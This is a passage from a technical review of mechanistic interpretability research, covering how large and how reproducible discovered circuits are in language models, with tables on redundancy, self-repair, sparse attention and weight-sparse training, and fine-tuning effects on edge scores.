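| IOI with three people | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Which of two objects is in a box | – | 1.11 | 0.65 |
| Which of eight objects is in a box | – | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| Adding two numbers | – | – | 0.93 |
| Adding three numbers | – | – | 0.90 |

Adding a third person to the prompt makes the IOI circuit less faithful in GPT-2 small and Qwen but more faithful in Llama. Going from two objects to eight improves Llama's circuit considerably, and adding a third number to addition problems makes little difference. These results give no consistent evidence that harder versions of a task need more edges. Kervadec and colleagues found that harder inputs need larger traces, but they were reproducing the whole output distribution.

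In the table, Llama's circuit for two-person IOI has 49 times as many edges as GPT-2 small's at the same edge fraction, and its faithfulness is 0.90 compared with 0.73. A fixed fraction therefore allows far more edges in a large model, and 5% may be too many to show whether a harder version of the task needs extra edges.

### Pooling unlike prompts

A dataset could also need a large circuit because its prompts use different mechanisms. Suppose two kinds of prompt each need 1,000 edges and share 400 of them. A circuit for the pooled dataset then needs 1,600 edges, although no single prompt needs more than 1,000.

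The same study tested pooling by mixing two tasks in equal parts. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found with addition prompts had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on finding objects in boxes. The circuit for the box task scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size found with the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, so a high score does not reveal that a circuit combines two mechanisms.

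Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit therefore contained only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, about 34,000, but was no less faithful on addition. Unless the box edges also help with addition, addition needs no more than about 2% of the graph, and the 5% limit was large enough for both tasks. This is indirect evidence that pooling prompts would increase the circuit size needed to reach a fixed target. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by measuring the smallest circuits for pooled and separate prompts at the same target.

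Mixing can also occur within one task. The researchers compared 136 pairs of versions of the same task that differed in one respect, such as word order or the number of people. In 43 pairs, each version's circuit worked on the other version; in 86, only one of the circuits did; and in 7, neither did. Those 7 pairs were all IOI or box prompts.

Pooling can also make circuits look smaller, because averaging over many prompts removes noise from the edge scores. With 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, Wu and Barez found that a circuit for the whole IOI dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance, while circuits for single prompts recovered less than 50% on average. On the exam questions, pooling a question with its paraphrases worked no better than using the question alone. Even similar prompts led to quite different circuits. For one IOI prompt, they compared the dataset's circuit with six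 found from the prompt and its variants, each with 500 edges. Only 66 edges appeared in all seven.

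## Redundant edges and competing circuits

Circuits for nearly identical IOI prompts share very few edges. This could be because the edge scores are noisy, or because many different sets of edges can each perform the task. If many sets can, a small sufficient circuit shows that the model can perform the task with few edges, but the intact model may use many more.

### Two edges that can each do the job

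We can add a third edge, z, to the earlier unit that caps x + y at 1, so that it outputs the capped sum plus 0.2z. All three edges carry the value 1.

| Edges removed | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | – |
| x | 1.2 | 0 |
| y | 1.2 | 0 |
| z | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| x and y | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Ablating one edge at a time gives x and y a score of zero, because either can replace the other, so z gets the entire score even though it supplies only a sixth of the output. Averaging each edge's effect over every order of removing the three edges gives x and y 0.5 each and z 0.2. It then takes all three edges to reach 90% of the total score, compared with one edge under single-edge ablation.

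This kind of redundancy makes single-edge scores look too concentrated and circuits look too small. Keeping only x reproduces 1.0 of the 1.2, or 83%, so a search with an 80% target could return a one-edge circuit.

### Later components that make up for a loss

In this example, y carries the same value whether or not x is there, but in a transformer, later components can also change what they do after an ablation. This is called self-repair. The best-known case is in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Ablating all three name mover heads lowers GPT-2 small's logit difference by only 5%, because other heads start copying the correct name. The circuit found by hand includes eight of these backup heads.

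McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one attention layer at a time and tracked the direct effect of each later layer, which is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the most likely token. When they ablated middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

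Part of this compensation came from another attention layer contributing more, as with the backup heads. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the most likely token's logit but lowered it less after the ablation. If a head adds 1 to a logit and an MLP subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

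Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text and defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is ablated and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Some of this is a by-product of normalisation. Ablating a head usually shrinks the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains:

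change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect),

where S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation. If the logit is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling is enough to produce the self-repair in the example. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect is largest, though they treat the figure as rough. Self-repair also varied a great deal between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original effect.

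The bias this introduces depends on which components get repaired. If every score shrank by 70%, the shares would stay the same. In the earlier list of ten invented edge scores, shrinking only the largest by 70% (from 40 to 12) would lower the top share from 40% to 28%, while shrinking only the other nine by 70% would raise it to 69%. McGrath and colleagues suspect that more important components are more robust to ablation. If so, ablation scores look less concentrated than direct effects, the opposite of the bias in the three-edge example.

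Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair does limited harm to circuit discovery. They think importance is so heavy-tailed that even a large fractional error rarely changes which components matter, although it may misclassify borderline ones. As with EAP scores, this argument supports the ranking of components but not the measured sizes of their contributions.

Backup heads also affect circuit size. A circuit can leave out the backups and still pass a faithfulness test as long as it keeps the main heads. A version of the IOI circuit with about half as many heads and no backups matched the model's logit difference about as well as the full circuit did.

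### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives the most thorough evidence on how much circuits vary when the task stays fixed. The researchers tested whether models copy rare and common words through different circuits. Each prompt consists of five tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens, and the first five tokens again. The model should continue with the target. The researchers used four bands of word frequency and a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency in the training data. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

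| Model | Edges in the graph | Average edge fraction | Average circuit size | Overlap of repeated runs (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 | 0.80 |
| 160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 0.59 |
| 410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 | 0.45 |
| 1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 | 0.48 |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 | 0.39 |

The 1B model breaks the downward trend because it has only 128 heads, compared with 384 in the 410M model, so its graph is an eighth of the size. Its circuits have about a quarter as many edges, which makes its edge fraction twice as high. The fractions also depend on the pruning threshold, which the researchers chose for each model by weighing circuit size against KL divergence. Moving to the next threshold up or down changes circuit size by a factor of two or three.

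The circuits capture the behaviour. In models larger than 70M, each circuit recovers at least 80% of the model's accuracy on the prompts used to find it. Removing a circuit reduces the model's accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the others. The 70M model is a poor test case because it gets only 30–67% of the prompts right to begin with.

Circuits for different frequency bands overlapped less than circuits for the same band, but only by 0.013 to 0.032. Circuits from repeated runs on a single band differed far more. In the 1.4B model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs. Even so, a circuit from one run was about as accurate on another run's prompts as on its own (the ratio was 0.99 to 1.02 across the models). Edges that seem specific to one run are therefore mostly interchangeable with others.

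Performance also carried over between bands. The researchers took the edges common to all five conditions and added edges from one band's circuit. The added edges helped other bands 81–97% as much as their own. (The paper describes the added edges as unique to one band, but the gains equal the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit, so the test seems to have restored everything outside the common set.)

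To check that their method could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from a memorised table after another. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. So the method's failure to find separate mechanisms for word frequency is some evidence that there are none, at least for circuits that merge token positions.

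The strict core, meaning edges found in all five conditions, kept 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the 70M model but only 14% in the 1.4B model. A looser core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70M. This gap would be expected if ACDC chooses among several workable routes, because an edge that is replaced in one run drops out of the strict core even if most runs keep it.

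### Keeping whole nodes or only the chosen edges

These accuracies come from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the circuit's own edges clean, as in the faithfulness tests described earlier. Many studies instead use source-level evaluation, which keeps all of a node's outgoing edges clean if at least one of them is in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected.

If a circuit contains one of a head's 200 outgoing edges, edge-level evaluation keeps only that edge, while source-level evaluation keeps all 200. The strict core in the 1.4B model has roughly 600 edges. If those edges came from half of the model's components, source-level evaluation would keep about 40,000 of the graph's 80,581 edges.

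The strict core's accuracy was 0.51 to 0.99 under source-level evaluation, compared with 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level. The increase ranged from 22 percentage points in the 70M model to 85 in the 1.4B model. Source-level evaluation restores the redundant edges around the core, so a core that barely works on its own can look almost perfect. An edge fraction that counts only the chosen edges therefore should not be paired with an accuracy measured at source level.

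### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for different IOI circuits in GPT-2 by learning a mask over its edges, then repeating the search with a penalty for reusing edges already found. They set all edges outside each circuit to zero. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, though both preferred the correct name on every prompt. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

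Twenty such searches gave circuits averaging about 930 edges, or 2.9% of the graph. Only 11 edges appeared in all twenty, while 7,382 edges, or 23% of the graph, appeared in at least one. The share of edges involved in IOI therefore depends on whether one counts a single circuit or every edge that appears in any of them.

Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over after an ablation. Their results don't establish this, because each circuit was tested with about 97% of the edges set to zero, which never happens in normal operation. Removing the first circuit from the full model left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. An independent second circuit would have kept working. The 96 shared edges may be essential, or the remaining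 edges may interfere. The search also had a completeness term, which presumably favours circuits whose removal breaks the task.

Some of the variety comes from the lenient target, which a circuit meets by giving the correct name a higher probability than the other name. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with a similar target, the lowest Jaccard overlap between any two IOI circuits was 0.06. When the target was KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 0.34.

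They also found a circuit with three edges that gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 10.7, then to the output. In the original IOI circuit, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of names it attends to. With nothing entering its query or key, it probably attends about equally to every earlier token. It would then suppress the repeated name twice and the correct name once, which gives the right answer without any of the steps in the original circuit. If so, the three edges are sufficient for most prompts but are little evidence of how the intact model solves the task.

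Removing these edges from the full model gives a striking case of redundancy.

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Single-edge ablation would score all three edges as irrelevant. The pattern is more complicated than the capped sum, because the edges form one chain and cutting any one of them breaks it. Any further damage from a second cut must come through other routes, for example because head 10.7 also feeds the last layer.

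### How many circuits can work

Researchers can count every working circuit in a very small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has 18 connections between neurons, and 85 circuits within it gave the right answer on all the test data. Each circuit had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

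Méloux and colleagues call this a problem of identifiability, a statistical term for whether the data determine a single answer. The median number of explanations, counting each interpretation of each circuit separately, rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in those with five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not reliably leave a single explanation.

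Their task has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so it is easy to pass, and their networks are very different from language models. However, they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. These circuits took the activations of the earlier layers as given, so a valid circuit for the whole network would also need a valid part covering those layers.

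Chen and colleagues offer a reason to expect many circuits in large models. If the output is roughly a sum of edge contributions, and the prediction stays the same as long as that sum reaches some threshold, then many different subsets of edges will be sufficient. Suppose 40 edges contribute 0.1 each and the answer is right whenever the total is at least 1. Any ten edges are then enough, which gives about 848 million sufficient sets of ten, and up to four of these can share no edges. A quarter of the edges is sufficient even though each contributes an equal 2.5% of the total, so a small sufficient circuit doesn't show that contributions are concentrated.

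The smallest circuit's size is still meaningful when many circuits can perform the task. In this example the minimum is ten edges, whichever ten one picks. Non-identifiability is a bigger problem for claims about which edges the model uses than for claims about how few edges could perform the task.

### Testing necessity and minimality

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these concerns into three statistical tests.

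- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence:** after one knocks out the circuit, the performance of what remains should carry no information about the performance of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit should change its score by more than removing an edge that does nothing. To estimate the effect of useless edges, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of the new edges.

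They applied the tests to two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

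A failure of independence means that the rest of the model still contains information relevant to the task, as expected if it contains substitutes. A failure of minimality is harder to interpret because the test removes one edge at a time. In the three-edge example, it would classify both x and y as unnecessary, although the circuit needs one of them. Some edges do seem to be unnecessary, since removing 20% of the edges from two of the trained-model circuits had little effect on how well they matched the model.

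A fairer test of a redundant component removes its possible substitutes first. The hand-found IOI circuit passes this test, because each of its heads contributes at least 1% of the logit difference once some set of other heads is removed. The circuit still fails a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compares the results. A greedy search found sets of heads whose removal left the two up to 3.09 apart in logit difference, which is 87% of the original value.

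### Is a shared core evidence of concentration?

Although the circuits vary, the edges that keep reappearing may be the ones that matter. Twenty random circuits, each containing 3% of the graph, would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them. Chen and colleagues' twenty circuits shared 11 edges, which alone gave more than 90% accuracy on IOI. When they barred the search from using the three-edge chain, it could no longer find an IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy.

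They did find circuits without the chain after splitting the prompts by the order of the names, and conclude that no part of it is indispensable. But splitting the prompts makes the task easier. If the answer is always the first name, a circuit can copy the first name without detecting which one is repeated. These circuits are therefore weak evidence that the model can do without the chain on the full task.

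The looser core in the copying task also supports the reply, and it reappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with subject-verb agreement. Edges found in at least three of five conditions recovered 99.6–103.8% of circuit accuracy on average. But those cores had 28 to 367 edges, compared with 30 to 386 in the average circuits for the three main frequency bands. The core is stable but hardly smaller than an ordinary circuit, so it adds little evidence of concentration beyond the circuits themselves.

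Some of the stability may also come from the search method. ACDC visits heads in a fixed order, and when Chen and colleagues shuffled the order within each layer, 174 edges appeared in every IOI circuit, about half of the average circuit's 353. In the copying task, circuits found with EAP-IG had an overlap of only 0.28 to 0.60 with ACDC's. For models above 160M, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy at ACDC's circuit sizes, so part of the disagreement comes from EAP-IG failing to find good circuits.

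A core could also consist of general machinery that a model uses for any text, like much of the core in Kervadec and colleagues' traces. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* partly checks this by comparing circuits of MLP neurons across tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, using the top 1% of neurons for each prompt, the IOI circuit had about 84 neurons and shared an average of 2 with the circuit for another task. A circuit for easy school science questions shared 22 of its 80. At this level, most of the neurons that recur across IOI prompts are specific to IOI, but the comparison doesn't show whether the same neurons would recur in a search for alternative circuits.

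## Training that concentrates or spreads the routes

Circuit sizes and edge fractions describe one trained model. A different training run might produce nearly the same predictions through far fewer routes. If so, the spread of contributions comes partly from training, and the task doesn't require it. Two teams have tested this, one by closing attention links and the other by setting most weights to zero.

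### Gates on attention links

Standard attention never gives an earlier position a weight of exactly zero, so every head reads at least a little from everywhere. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate to each link between two positions in each head. The gate is open with probability

σ(q · k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−q·k)),

where q and k are the query and key vectors that the head already uses. If q · k is 3, the gate is open 95% of the time, and if it is −3, only 5%. A closed gate multiplies the attention weight by zero. The other weights don't grow to compensate, so a head can also move nothing at all.

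Draye and colleagues started from pretrained models and trained them further to minimise the expected number of open gates while keeping the next-token loss at or below a target. The training procedure automatically increases the pressure to close gates when the loss is below the target and reduces it when the loss is above.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
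| Tokens per training text | 64 | 512 |
| Links kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Links into an average token, per head | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| Links into an average token, all heads | about 10 | about 1,200 |

The last two rows assume that the percentages refer to the positions a token can attend to. The higher loss corresponds to a drop of about 2% in the typical probability of the correct token in GPT-2 and 4% in OLMo-7B. OLMo-7B also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. Despite the similar attention percentages, a token in the sparse OLMo-7B still receives over 100 times as many links as one in the sparse GPT-2, partly because its texts are longer.

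Some of the closed links probably carried little information. In the original GPT-2, heads in later layers direct much of their attention to the first token, which is common when no token is useful to a head but its attention weights must still sum to 1. In the sparse model, this attention falls to about zero from layer 5 onwards. The gates let a head attend to no tokens, so part of the reduction comes from removing a side effect of standard attention.

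### Circuits after sparse training

Draye and colleagues then ranked heads and edges by the effect of patching each one, and counted how many they had to keep to reproduce 90% of the logit difference. They tested GPT-2 on IOI and greater-than, and OLMo-7B on a longer IOI task and a docstring task. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. On a single prompt that repeats a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61.

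The comparison may overstate the difference between the models. Patching one component at a time underestimates the importance of redundant components. The original models are probably more redundant, so they may have smaller circuits than this ranking identifies.

A second test used attribution graphs, which normally don't show which attention heads contribute to each edge. Draye and colleagues scored each head by how much the weight of an edge between two features changed when they blocked the paths through that head. They trained cross-layer transcoders for both versions of GPT-2 and built ten graphs. Accounting for 90% of an edge's score took 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the other version, and 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs (a pair is one head's link between two positions).

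For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the connection between the features for "large" and the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model. Scoring also takes much less computation in the sparse model because closed links are known to contribute nothing, and the time per graph fell from several hours to several minutes.

### Mostly zero weights

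In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on Python code while keeping the weights themselves sparse. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

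They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask over nodes, which are neurons, attention channels, and places where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. They replaced each removed node with its average value over the training data and looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

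The circuits had roughly 16 times fewer edges than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double quotes, and an attention head uses the two signals to find the mark and copy its type.

Part of the 16-fold difference comes from how Gao and colleagues count edges. They prune nodes, then count every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes. A dense circuit in which 50 nodes all feed another 50 has 2,500 edges, even if most of them hardly matter. Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be better, and doing so would probably shrink the dense circuits more than the sparse ones.

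Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, a much larger increase than sparse attention requires. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights performs better and has smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

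### Do the pruned circuits match the model?

A replication on models trained on simple stories also found smaller circuits in the sparse models, clearly on two tasks and less consistently on a third. But its author presented the evidence, mentioned earlier, that pruning can find circuits the model doesn't use.

One test used a meaningless task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". The model had no reason to learn a circuit for this task, but pruning found one of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability of over 95%. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.

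In other cases, the circuit did a real task differently from the full model. In the full model, a head attended strongly from the last token to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the value nodes it kept were active almost only on names. Some nodes also responded to different things after pruning.

The clearest failure was on a simplified IOI task, where the pronoun at the end should match the first of two names. Every pruning prompt had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The full model didn't use this shortcut, since it gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% when both names had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits scored close to zero on same-gender prompts.

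Normalisation explains some of this, just as it explains some self-repair. It scales up whatever remains after pruning, so a few nodes that each push weakly towards the right answer can look sufficient. Holding the scaling at its original values made the circuits much larger, and made them generalise better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

These results don't transfer directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits. The replication replaced removed nodes with zero because this gave smaller circuits. Its author later thought that average values might have been more faithful, though they would have given circuits of about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The author also stressed that the results are evidence against the pruning method and provide little evidence about weight-sparse training itself.

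Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test, which replaces each removed node with values it takes on other text instead of its average. As evidence for the circuits, they found that removing the circuit from the full model severely damaged performance. Stronger evidence comes from a circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all earlier tokens. A long list should dilute this signal, and the full model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

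In the discussion of the replication, one researcher suggested a pruning test that removes random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of what is outside the circuit, instead of removing everything outside it at once. Removing everything at once lets the search pick nodes whose effects happen to cancel, and a circuit that depends on such cancellation should fail the suggested test.

### Testing weights without pruning

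In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual MLP weights instead of circuits. They set one weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a rule describing when the weight matters, for example "after a speech verb". To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies and measure how much of the lost performance returns.

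A rule passes if restoring the weight where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the loss, restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens. It also has to hold up on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
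| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

This supports the claim that sparse training changes the model itself, since the test uses the full model and doesn't search for a circuit. It doesn't show that any particular circuit is correct, and at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable rule. The sparse models also have many more weights whose removal raises the loss by at least 0.0001. This is direct evidence that single weights matter more in them, as expected when a model computes with far fewer weights.

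### What sparse models say about dense ones

Draye and colleagues' result is good evidence that a model can match GPT-2's performance with less diffuse attention, but it doesn't show that the original model relies on only 0.22% of its links. They note that keeping only the top few links per token in an already trained model breaks its performance, so the model needs further training to work with so few.

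That training changes which routes the model uses. On the IOI and greater-than tasks, the most important heads in the sparse and original GPT-2 overlapped by 40–50%. For individual attention links, the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Circuits found in the sparse model are therefore a poor guide to those in the original.

The weight-sparse models suggest that density also has benefits. If the same ability takes 100 times as much computation with sparse weights, spreading many functions over shared weights is probably an efficient use of a limited model. Giving up attention links seems to have a much smaller downside than giving up weights. Elimadi's adversarially trained GPT-2 needed fewer edges to reach high faithfulness targets, which is another case where training changed the size of a circuit without changing the task.

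To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", simple maps between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. These are preliminary results from two hand-picked signals in a four-layer model, but they suggest that sparse and dense models can represent some of the same information.

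### Reinforcement learning and edge scores

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't penalize routes, but it can still change how concentrated their contributions are. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* compares EAP scores in four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models before and after further training. The training methods were PPO and GRPO, which reward good answers the model writes itself, and DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers collected in advance.

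The researchers chose maths questions that both models in a pair answered correctly, and computed edge scores on the first part of each model's own answer. They measured how heavy the tails of the score distribution were with excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution. It is the average fourth power of the scores' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of the variance, minus 3.

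Kurtosis can be converted into a rough measure of concentration. If a fraction p of the edges had scores of equal size, half positive and half negative, and the rest had scores of zero, the excess kurtosis would be 1/p − 3. The table applies this formula to the longest excerpts available from the MATH benchmark.

| Model | Training | Kurtosis before | Kurtosis after | Equivalent fraction of edges |
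|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | 303 | 189 | 0.33% → 0.52% |
| Mistral | PPO | 285 | 220 | 0.35% → 0.45% |
| Distilled Qwen | GRPO | 1,270 | 920 | 0.08% → 0.11% |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | 849 | 761 | 0.12% → 0.13% |

Reinforcement learning made the scores less concentrated, but they stayed extremely heavy-tailed. The paper describes a graph in which each attention or MLP step is one node, which gives DeepSeek-Math about 1,900 edges. On that graph, the scores went from being concentrated in the equivalent of about six edges to about ten. A few outliers could account for this change, because kurtosis depends heavily on the largest scores. The most extreme EAP scores on IOI were products of the approximation.

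The average absolute score also rose, by 7% in DeepSeek-Math and 13% in Mistral, but fell by 4% in the DPO model. There were exceptions, such as Mistral's kurtosis, which increased on all three benchmarks for the shortest excerpts. Each model in a pair also processed its own answers, so some of the change may come from differences in the text rather than in the models' internal routes.

The researchers think that the model's exploration of different answers during training spreads the scores. To test this, they trained a smaller Qwen model with either moderate or high randomness in its answers. With moderate randomness, its accuracy on school maths problems reached 51.2%, and the scores spread out more. With high randomness, accuracy stalled at about 36.5% and the scores changed less. The scores spread more in the run with higher accuracy, but the level of randomness affects learning as a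 whole, so the test doesn't show that spreading the scores improved accuracy.

### New heads in reasoning models

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) studied which attention heads enter a model's circuits when it learns to write long chains of reasoning. For problems from AIME, a difficult school maths competition, they used EAP-IG to build circuits of 5,000 edges, under 3% of the graph of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The original model's circuits contained 56 heads.

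| Further training | Heads not in the original circuits |
|---|---|
| Imitating a stronger model's reasoning (distillation) | 32 |
| Supervised training on worked solutions | 34 |
| GRPO on problems from the same dataset | 19 |
| GRPO on easier school problems | 20 |

About two thirds of the original heads remained after distillation. With the 32 new ones, the circuit contained roughly 69 of the model's 336 heads, or 21%, up from 17%. Distillation therefore replaced many heads but widened the circuit only modestly. During GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving the circuits, and fewer new ones remained at the end. This may depend on the starting model, because GRPO added many more heads when Park and colleagues applied it to a small Llama model.

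Because the number of edges was fixed, these experiments can't show whether the circuits became larger. They also can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the text, because each model's circuit came from the opening of an answer in its own style, with an answer in the other style as the corrupted prompt. Some of the new heads may only help produce phrases such as "Okay, so I have this problem".

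Ablation gave mixed evidence on whether the new heads matter. Setting a few of them to zero in the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the 2025 AIME from 26.6% to 16.6%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the same kind of ablation raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 40.0% to 53.3%.

More active heads don't always mean better performance. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, and Park and colleagues found that many more heads were active when it answered without one. It scored 80.0% on the 2024 AIME with reasoning and 30.0% without. When they ablated some of the extra heads, the AIME score without reasoning rose to 36.6%, but the score on an easier competition fell from 67.4% to 61.4%.
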